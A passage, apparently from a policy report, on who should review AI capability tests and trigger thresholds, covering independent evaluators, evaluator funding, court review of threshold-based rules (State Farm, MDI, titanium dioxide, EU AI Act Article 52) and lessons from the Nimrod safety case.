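No reviewer in the table does well on everything, but the work is fairly easy to divide. A panel could examine the test and the cut score when a regulator adopts the rule. Evaluators could then check the runs and elicitation, which need a new review for each model. A public authority should make the final decision, because a developer can ignore advice from anyone else.

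California has some of these pieces. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation system. Finding enough experts without conflicts of interest may be difficult. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

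### Payment, confidentiality and scope

Anthropic took a further step in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

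Critics doubted that this would be enough. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on the law and security site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for NPR, Huo (2026) reported wider doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some outside evaluators receive money from the developers they help evaluate, and that the same few funders recur across the field. An evaluator that needs another contract may soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. METR did its Mythos 5.1 assessment unpaid, which removes the most direct conflict of interest.

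Reviewers can still have personal ties to the companies whose arguments they review. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer because better disclosure would not fix it. But METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever the company writes.

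Confidentiality can hide weak reviewing as well as trade secrets. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged after the November redactions that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second reviewer with the same access would help, particularly if a regulator chose that reviewer.

Scope is easier to fix, because a reviewer can state it in a sentence or two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their METR review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only that report can find gaps in the reasoning, but they cannot discover that the company misread its own logs. If a company said only that METR had reviewed its report, readers could not tell this review from the much deeper one two weeks later.

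### Who checks the NSA's threshold

When a government sets the cut score, someone needs to review its argument too. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director sets the classified threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this concentrates authority in one official and leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors.

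Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Such centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to covered models.

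Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. The proposal gives no dollar figure for the cost.

This would probably catch some technical errors, and it avoids handing classified tasks to new organisations, but it is weaker on independence. Liu sees an advantage in the centres' existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark, but those relationships may also make the centres reluctant to tell an agency that its threshold is wrong. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also appoint the centres. An assessor who also reported to Congress would be better protected. The assignment should also cover the choice of tasks and the cut score, because confirming that a model crossed the threshold would not test the threshold itself.

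### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

An expert, independent reviewer can still have no effect. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

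Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged 179 to involve significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

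Companies may have acted on some of the warnings counted in the 86%. A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as having no documented response. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate. But regulators and customers rely on the same public record, and in most of these cases they could not tell from it whether anyone had fixed the problem.

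Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, remedy and follow-up. For scores used to trigger obligations, the rules could require the developer to answer each serious objection in writing by a fixed date, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. If the objection concerned a low score that would release the developer from a duty, the duty would continue until the public authority accepted the answer.

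## How courts examine decisions based on tests and thresholds

If a public authority refuses to release a developer from a duty, the developer can usually sue. Judges check whether officials had the legal power to impose the duty and whether their reasons fit the evidence, but they will not rerun the hacking test or pick a better cut score. In *Albemarle* and *Debra P.*, trial judges heard evidence about the tests themselves. But a judge reviewing a regulator's decision normally works from the file that officials had when they made it, so an argument missing from that file is hard to add later.

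### The seatbelt case

US courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained that standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to rely almost entirely on automatic belts that people could easily detach. The department's road safety agency cancelled the requirement, saying it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

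The Court found that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, although the agency still accepted that airbags worked. The Court also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them at more than twice the rate for manual belts. Unlike a manual belt, which drivers must fasten on each trip, an automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it.

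The judgment lists four grounds on which a rule would normally fail. The table applies them to a rule that delays any model scoring above 50% on the hacking test.

| Ground | How the hacking rule could fail |
|---|---|
| Officials relied on a factor that Congress did not intend them to consider | They chose 50% because a favoured company's model had scored 48% |
| They entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | They never mention sampling error, although a model that scores 52% could easily have an expected score below 50% |
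| Their explanation runs counter to the evidence | They call the practice systems realistic, but their own consultants reported otherwise |
| Their explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or expertise | They claim that the delay will stop criminals from using models they have already downloaded |

The Court accepted that officials often have to decide before the evidence is complete, but they cannot simply cite "substantial uncertainty". They must explain how the available evidence led to their choice and, generally, why they acted without looking for more. A regulator that cannot measure how many dangerous models the hacking test misses could therefore still set a cut score if it admitted the gap and explained its choice. The Court also refused to consider reasons that lawyers thought of after the decision.

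Four justices dissented on the belts. Pierce (2026) recounts the partial dissent by William Rehnquist, who considered a change of administration a reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits. Part of that argument seems right for trigger scores, because how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm is partly a value judgement. A new government might decide that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times, which would raise the probability of danger needed to trigger a duty from 5% to about 17%. It would still have to explain the change, and an election would not be a reason to revise what the test measures.

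A later Department of Justice filing says that after the loss in court, the Secretary of Transportation required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

An agency could not lawfully delay a release without statutory authority, even if it had an excellent validity argument. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must first decide for themselves whether Congress authorised an agency's action, and only then apply *State Farm*. This first step has become harder for agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

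### A gas model applied to a solid

The closest American precedent for a trigger score concerns MDI, a chemical used to make foams and coatings. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit described how the EPA decided which of 189 air pollutants were "high risk". Companies that cut their total emissions by 90% could postpone stricter limits for six years, and make up for a smaller cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another. If the pollutant with the smaller cut was high risk, the extra cut in the other counted for a tenth as much.

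The EPA calculated a ratio for each pollutant by dividing the concentration people might breathe near a typical plant by the concentration they could tolerate for 70 years without ill effects. A ratio of 10 or more made the pollutant high risk. For MDI, in micrograms per cubic metre, the ratio was

5.02 / 0.05 ≈ 100

which was ten times the cut-off. But the 5.02 was the same for all 189 pollutants. It came from a computer model of a generic gas leaving a ten-metre chimney at 20°C, at a rate of ten tons a year.

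MDI is a solid at 20°C, and it usually spreads as fine particles. When the industry association pointed this out, the EPA replied that plants probably released MDI at higher temperatures, although the record showed that it was still solid at 37°C. The EPA had also dropped a planned "reality check" against actual emissions, because only large plants reported theirs. It therefore disregarded the association's evidence that no plant released more than ten tons of MDI a year.

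The court cancelled the designation. It agreed that agencies need simplified models and do not have to justify them again for every chemical, but it found no rational relationship between this model and the known behaviour of MDI. It also said that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely judges will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. The court rejected one of the association's objections for lack of such evidence. The association had argued that MDI leaked from many points in a plant instead of one chimney, but it did not show that MDI was unusual in this respect.

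The court's second reason for cancelling the designation concerned the tolerable concentration. The EPA had said it would count only serious effects, such as cancer or reproductive harm. The 0.05 figure came from a study of nasal lesions in rats, and the EPA's lawyer admitted that nobody had checked whether the effects behind such figures were serious. The EPA had defined the construct but used a number that measured something broader.

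xAI could have made a similar objection if a regulator had automatically applied the 50% MASK limit to its coding model. It would have needed specific evidence that the standard test was a poor fit, such as results from the same model running with coding software. A regulator that only took the score into account would probably face less searching review. Hard thresholds therefore leave an agency more exposed in court.

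The EPA had not invited public comment on its toxicity database, and the court accepted this because the data constrained nobody until a rule applied them. By the same logic, an agency could probably compile a library of benchmarks without much legal risk, but it would have to defend a benchmark once a duty depended on it.

The result can differ when a company tries to escape a duty. In *American Forest & Paper Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the same court decided in 2002, the paper industry wanted methanol removed from the list of hazardous air pollutants. The EPA had no official tolerable concentration for methanol, so the industry proposed its own "safe exposure level". The EPA refused to remove methanol, and the industry lost its challenge. The facts of the two cases differ, but the outcomes are compatible with a lighter burden for imposing a duty than for escaping one.

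### Science standards in a statute

Congress can also specify what a scientific justification must contain. Since 2016, section 26 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, has required the EPA to use science in a way consistent with the "best available science". The requirement covers decisions about testing chemicals, reviewing new ones and restricting those in use. The EPA must consider reasonableness, relevance, clear documentation, uncertainty and peer review, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The statute ties reasonableness to the intended use of the information.

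The EPA must also base these decisions on the "weight of the scientific evidence", which means considering how strong and relevant each study is and how the studies fit together, instead of picking the one that supports its preferred result.

An AI statute could copy most of section 26. The regulator would then have to document how the hacking test is graded, report the test's error rates and say who had checked them. But section 26 covers the quality of evidence, not how much risk is too much, so an AI statute would need a separate requirement to justify the cut score.

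It should also distinguish between imposing a duty and ordering more tests. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would write both standards into the EPA's power to require testing and have the agency consider whether it lacks sufficient information that meets them. If an AI regulator had to win a dispute over the quality of existing evidence before it could ask for better evidence, developers could delay the tests that would settle the question.

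### The Pfizer and Tetra Laval tests

European Union institutions must also give reasons for their decisions. On complex scientific questions, the EU courts traditionally step in only if officials made a "manifest error of assessment", misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how much discretion this leaves. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to speed their growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. It said that authorities may act before a risk is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical one, and that they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If they depart from their experts' opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific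 standard.

An AI regulator could therefore restrict a model that its scientific panel considered safe, but it would need to do more than call the panel too optimistic. For example, it might explain that the panel relied on tests with weak elicitation and cite results from better tools.

In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out a more searching test. Judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusions drawn from it. The Commission had prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, which makes drink cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottle machines. The Court upheld the annulment of the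 prohibition.

That final check is close to what a validity argument is meant to establish. The case also involved a prediction about future behaviour, much like a claim that criminals will use a model once it is released.

Companies do win under these standards. Schrepel (2025) found that the EU courts at least partly overruled 27.47% of the competition decisions that reached them from Margrethe Vestager's time as commissioner. The figure is weak evidence of how often such decisions are wrong, because companies choose which ones to challenge, and competition law differs from the regulation of hazards.

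### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. According to the General Court of the European Union in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), a French agency proposed in May 2016 that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee agreed by consensus on a weaker category, suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted the weaker category in a regulation dated October 2019. The classification covered powders in which at least 1% of the material consisted of particles at most ten micrometres across.

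One study was decisive. Rats that inhaled titanium dioxide had developed lung tumours, but very large amounts of fairly harmless dust can also overwhelm the lungs and lead to tumours. The committee therefore had to show that the rats' lungs had not been too overloaded for the result to count. It estimated how much space the dust took up using the relationship

volume = mass / density

The committee used the standard density of individual titanium dioxide particles. The particles in the study were so small that they tended to clump together, and clumps are less dense because they contain gaps. If the clumps were half as dense as single particles, the same mass of dust would fill twice as much space, and the overload could have been worse than the committee calculated.

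Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide sued, and in November 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) reports that the General Court found the committee's finding about overload implausible because the committee had not accounted for clumping, and that the Commission had repeated the mistake by relying on the committee. The General Court also held that the law allowed this classification only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas the danger here came from inhaling too many small particles.

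France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Tamara Ćapeta, the Court of Justice's adviser on the case, sided with them. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes her: "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists." She thought the committee had known about clumping and chosen the standard density anyway, and that its poor explanation of this choice did not prove it had ignored the problem.

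On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself that the density value was wrong, because that question required a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. In the key passage, which Kila quotes, the Court of Justice found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had considered clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission. The Court did not rule on the argument about intrinsic properties.

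The two courts' reasoning differs less than it appears to. To decide that the committee should have considered clumping, judges had to accept that clumping mattered, which is partly a scientific judgement. But that judgement was fairly safe, since nobody disputed that the particles clump or that clumps take up more room.

The Court of Justice did not object to one study being decisive. It held that officials assessing all the evidence may give some of it more weight. An AI regulator could likewise rely mainly on one human uplift trial, but it would need to address the trial's known weaknesses in writing.

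The classification failed nine years after the French proposal because of a gap in the written reasoning. The Court did not find that titanium dioxide is safe. A few paragraphs defending the standard density might have saved the classification, because the judges were not supposed to remake a scientific choice.

### Contesting systemic-risk status

The EU's AI Act already lets developers dispute this kind of trigger. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can also submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

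The trigger here is an amount of computing, used as a proxy for capability. The dispute is still about validity, because the developer has to show that the inference from computing to capability fails for its model. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but a fault in the training data left the model well behind its competitors. An accurate computing figure would then lead to a wrong conclusion about the model's capability.

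The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer. It expects actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's design and training data. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still has the same capabilities. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so submitting weak arguments does not delay those duties.

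Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a developer mainly needs to show how its model ranks against others. As with ImageNet, a model's rank is easier to support than its level of capability, so a developer could win an Article 52 dispute with less validation than it would need to claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The Commission accepts that the standard will rise as the best models improve, so a model that counts as high-impact one year might not the next, even though it could do just as much harm.

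The Commission has said it will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That sounds stricter than the Act's "sufficiently substantiated", so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had set a higher standard than the Act does. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the developer respond to a draft, and it must give reasons for its decision. After the titanium dioxide case, those reasons should address the developer's specific evidence. A letter to the imaginary developer that only repeated the computing figure would risk annulment.

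If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. This duty works like the expiry conditions in a filed validity argument.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Six months is a long time in AI for a mistaken designation to last, although the developer could challenge the original decision in court without waiting.

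### Classified tests and private thresholds

The EPA had published its assumptions, so the association in the MDI case could object that the agency had modelled a solid as a gas. Nobody outside government could make an equivalent objection to the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. A developer might learn that its model was covered without learning which tasks it had passed.

The developer might not be able to sue at all. US courts generally review final agency decisions that have legal consequences. Because a developer joins this scheme voluntarily, a judge could decide that a designation imposes nothing the developer did not accept. That would change if a binding rule used the designation to restrict a release. The selection of the scheme's "trusted partners" would be even harder to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no published criteria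 define who qualifies, so a rejected company could not easily show that officials had misapplied a standard.

Courts can sometimes review decisions that rest on secret evidence. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The court held that the company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property. Judges can also read classified material privately. But a judge who examines a secret benchmark this way has no opposing party to point out its faults, and would probably defer to the NSA on whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

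An unclassified summary of the validity argument would help. It could define the capability, explain how officials derived the threshold and report error rates without revealing any tasks. Cleared experts could examine the rest.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) uses a similar arrangement for confidential evidence. It applies when the Commission is considering a fine, but not to Article 52 disputes. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. It can see redacted versions of the documents mentioned in those findings, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted files. But the right of access excludes the internal papers of the Commission and its scientific panel. If the only explanation of a cut score were in those papers, the developer might never see it. A rule could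 prevent this by requiring the findings to include the validity argument.

Courts have even less basis for reviewing thresholds that companies set for themselves. *State Farm* applies to government agencies, so nobody could use it to challenge xAI's choice of 50% on MASK. California's SB 53 does let the state's attorney general seek penalties from large developers that break their published frameworks. In such a case, a judge could decide whether a company had broken its own 50% limit without asking whether MASK measures anything relevant to losing control of a model.

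When a public authority adopts or approves a company's threshold, it makes its own decision, which courts may be able to review. The authority would then need reasons for accepting the threshold other than that the company chose it.

### Easier to defend or easier to attack

A filed validity argument would give challengers a list of assumptions to attack. The association won on the second point in the MDI case partly because the EPA had stated in writing that it would count only serious health effects. Industry's use of the Information Quality Act suggests that companies will pursue any grounds for challenge they are given.

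But agencies also lose cases when they leave an issue unaddressed. The road safety agency had nothing in its file about airbags alone, and the European committee did not explain its choice of density. A template requiring officials to list known rebuttals and answer them would probably have exposed both gaps before the decisions. It might also have led the EPA to notice that it was modelling a solid as a gas. Officials lost all of these cases, so the cases can show how decisions fail but can't show how often. The D.C. Circuit has remarked that few rules fail this kind of review.

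Filing also affects what judges have to decide. If officials have considered an objection and given a plausible answer, a challenger has to persuade judges to prefer a different scientific view, which they are reluctant to do. But the challenger can use an objection that was listed and left unanswered as proof that officials knew about it. If a regulator for the hacking test records that the test leaves out attacks on employees, it should therefore also explain why the threshold still makes sense. It could say, for example, that the rule covers only software attacks and that a separate test covers deception.

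On balance, filing a validity argument should make a sound decision easier to defend and a weak one easier to overturn. The main danger is that a court will overturn a sound rule because of a minor fault in a long document. The Clean Air Act limits this danger for procedural errors by letting courts overturn a rule for such an error only if it was so serious that the rule would probably have been significantly different without it. An AI statute could apply the same standard to faults in a validity argument. It could also let judges keep the duty in force for a fixed period while officials fix the reasoning, as US courts sometimes do with other rules.

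## Whether the requirement would become costly paperwork

A developer could file a validity argument that satisfies a court and still release the model as planned. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 40% on the hacking test has announced an April launch. A security specialist spends March writing the argument instead of attacking the practice systems with better tools. The specialist's job is to justify the release, so the file mostly lists rebuttals that have good answers. A reviewer with a dozen other files to read confirms that every field has an entry, and the developer releases the model on schedule.

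This could happen without anyone being dishonest or lazy. If filings usually went this way, the requirement would do harm by taking time away from testing and leaving people more confident than before. Something very similar happened with a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe inside the fuselage. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

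BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, drew up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005. The review's summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as tolerable. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

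Many of the errors would have been easy to find. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that the safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in a part of the aircraft that had neither. The safety case also stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988.

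Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected these statements. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who operated the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A filing for the hacking test could go wrong in the same way. It might describe the model's set of attack tools as working when one of them had crashed on every run. A reviewer would have to open the logs to find the error.

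Haddon-Cave quotes similar evidence about rail safety auditors from an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident, and he still calls safety cases invaluable. The accident therefore does not show that the aircraft would have been safer without one. Also, inquiries follow crashes, so they don't examine the safety cases that led engineers to fix a hazard in time.

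### Writing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret ambiguous evidence the same way. She proposes having them try to show that the system is unsafe instead. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), an account of one of her talks, she considers it futile to use hazard analysis to prove safety and would rather engineers design safety in from the start.

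In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a related problem they call "probative blindness", in which safety work gives assurance even where none is warranted. Such work gives no one good reason to change their beliefs, because it would have led to the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

A calculation shows how little such a file is worth. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that developers can produce an acceptable argument for 99% of the harmless ones and 95% of the dangerous ones. The probability that a model with an acceptable argument is dangerous is

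(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19

so a reader should lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%. If only 30% of the dangerous models could get an argument accepted, the estimate would fall to 7%. A reader cannot tell from one polished file which of these situations applies. It depends on how often reviewers reject arguments for dangerous models.

A rule based on Leveson's remedy could require every filing to include a case against its own claim. A specialist assigned to prove that the 40% model can break into real networks would study the runs where it nearly succeeded and give it better tools for those. The developer would then have to respond to the results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend a milder version, in which the people developing a safety case look for reasons it might fail, then record each one and how they resolved it.

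The improvement may be only partial. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would write about managing risk instead of assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. An employee assigned to argue against a release may also do so half-heartedly. And a critic can nearly always imagine another attack, so somebody still has to decide when the search for danger has gone far enough.

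Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil and gas, puts more faith in the regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts the point about confirmation bias but says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging each safety case. The same emphasis seems right for AI, where the case against a claim is more likely to matter if someone outside the company writes it and the release has to wait for an answer.

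### Evidence that written arguments improve safety

Neither side has good data. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support the claim. He helped develop the offshore regime, so he has a stake in its reputation, but he concedes that few rigorous studies exist. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes at the same time.

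Wilkinson relies mainly on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review collected perceived benefits, and those perceptions may be wrong.

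Three safety-case researchers at the University of York are more critical of their own field. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". The main study of whether safety cases work, which NASA published in 2017, used only existing literature and interviews. Habli and his colleagues point out that other safety methods are equally hard to evaluate, and they do not conclude that safety cases are worthless. They also note that a safety case takes money and effort that could go to other safety work. It is therefore useful to compare a safety case with the other work the same people could have done.

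Habli and his colleagues sketch a study that would make this comparison for aircraft software. Some projects would produce a structured safety case, others a detailed log of hazards, and others the documents that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would check whether engineers came to understand the software's hazards better, then count safety events over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for ordinary wheel brakes but reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, written arguments are most useful for unfamiliar technology, which would favour requiring them for AI. But this is a hypothesis, and the study would be expensive.

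Evidence from educational testing addresses the narrower question of what people supply when professional standards ask for validity evidence. *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests* (Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons, 2008) examined reviews of 283 published tests in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a standard reference work. About half reported evidence about the test's content or its correlation with another current measure. Fewer than 3% reported evidence about how people arrive at their answers, and fewer than 3% about the consequences of using the test. A 2010 follow-up study searched journals and conference papers and also found almost nothing on consequences.

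Test publishers seem to supply the evidence that is easiest to collect. AI developers would probably do the same, writing at length about grading but briefly about whether practice systems resemble real ones. A form with a separate field for each link in the validity argument would at least make the gaps visible, but it could also encourage developers to fill the difficult fields with vague sentences.

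Requiring validity evidence may not produce meaningful studies. In the Center for Assessment remarks on validity theory, a testing adviser says that federal peer review distracts American states from such studies. The adviser adds that even when the evidence is bad, evaluators can rarely tell a state to abandon a test already in use, so they look for ways to improve it. This is one practitioner's opinion, and peer review did lead Maine and Nebraska to change their tests. Still, the difficulty of dropping a test already in use is a reason to require the validity argument before any obligation depends on the test.

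### Industry's objections to the EU Code

Two filings on drafts of the EU's code of practice present the developers' side of the argument. Both are published in the German parliament's lobby register, and neither names its author. They argue from the point of view of companies that build general-purpose models and are best read as lobbying.

The first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to having companies report every six months on whether they were following their safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. It argues that these reports would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It proposes that companies instead report when a model's risk profile changes substantially. It also opposes a proposed commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, because this could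 discourage companies from automating the work.

The second, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, criticises a requirement to submit an adequacy assessment four weeks after notifying the authorities about a model. Developers would often still be training the model at that point, so they would have to describe its risks before running the most informative tests. This is a good objection to requiring conclusions early, but it does not apply to requiring the test plan early. A plan is useful because the developer writes it before seeing the results.

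The same filing says that mandatory external assessment would use up limited resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". It proposes encouraging outside assessment instead, and only where a model poses additional risks, its developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available. The final Code kept the requirement but made exceptions that partly match the first and third of these conditions. It did not exempt developers with enough expertise of their own, which was sensible because expertise does not remove a developer's interest in a favourable result.

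The filing argues in part that experts are still working out how to assure the validity of external tests, but developers' internal tests have the same problem. If nobody can yet say whether an outsider's hacking test measures the right thing, a developer's low score on its own test needs just as much explanation. The shortage of qualified assessors is a better objection, since a validity requirement would draw on the same small group of people.

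Neither filing quantifies the burden of the measures it opposes. Both would be more persuasive if they included an estimate of the hours the reports would take and specified which tests would not be run as a result.

### What a filing would cost

The original safety case for the Nimrod took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second safety case at more than £3 million. These figures cover a whole fleet of ageing aircraft, so they are little help in estimating the cost of defending one test score, but they show that a customer can spend a lot of money on a document that misses the main danger.

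Nobody yet routinely files validity arguments for AI test scores that trigger obligations, so any estimate of the work involved is a guess. Suppose an argument has 30 assumptions, as many as Raymond and colleagues listed for one student assessment form, and a specialist needs eight hours to write up each one. The developer of the imaginary 40% model spent 400 hours on elicitation, so the 240 hours of writing would add 60% to that work.

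At $250 an hour, each filing costs $60,000 to write, which is a small sum here. The earlier example measured harm in units equal to the cost of one false alarm. A test with weak elicitation caused 1,680 units of harm per 1,000 models, and a good test caused 540. If a false alarm costs $20 million, improving the test is worth about $23 million per model. The filings would pay for themselves if one in 380 led a developer to notice and fix elicitation as weak as in the example.

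The calculation changes if the specialists would otherwise have spent those 240 hours on testing. Suppose that losing their time lowers the test's sensitivity by one percentage point. With 20% of models dangerous and a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost per model is

0.2 × 0.01 × 19 × $20 million = $760,000

This is more than twelve times the cost of the writing. The filings would now have to fix about one weak test in 28 to break even. All these inputs are invented, but they suggest that the industry was right, in its own filings, to worry more about engineers' time than about money.

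### Ways to reduce the burden

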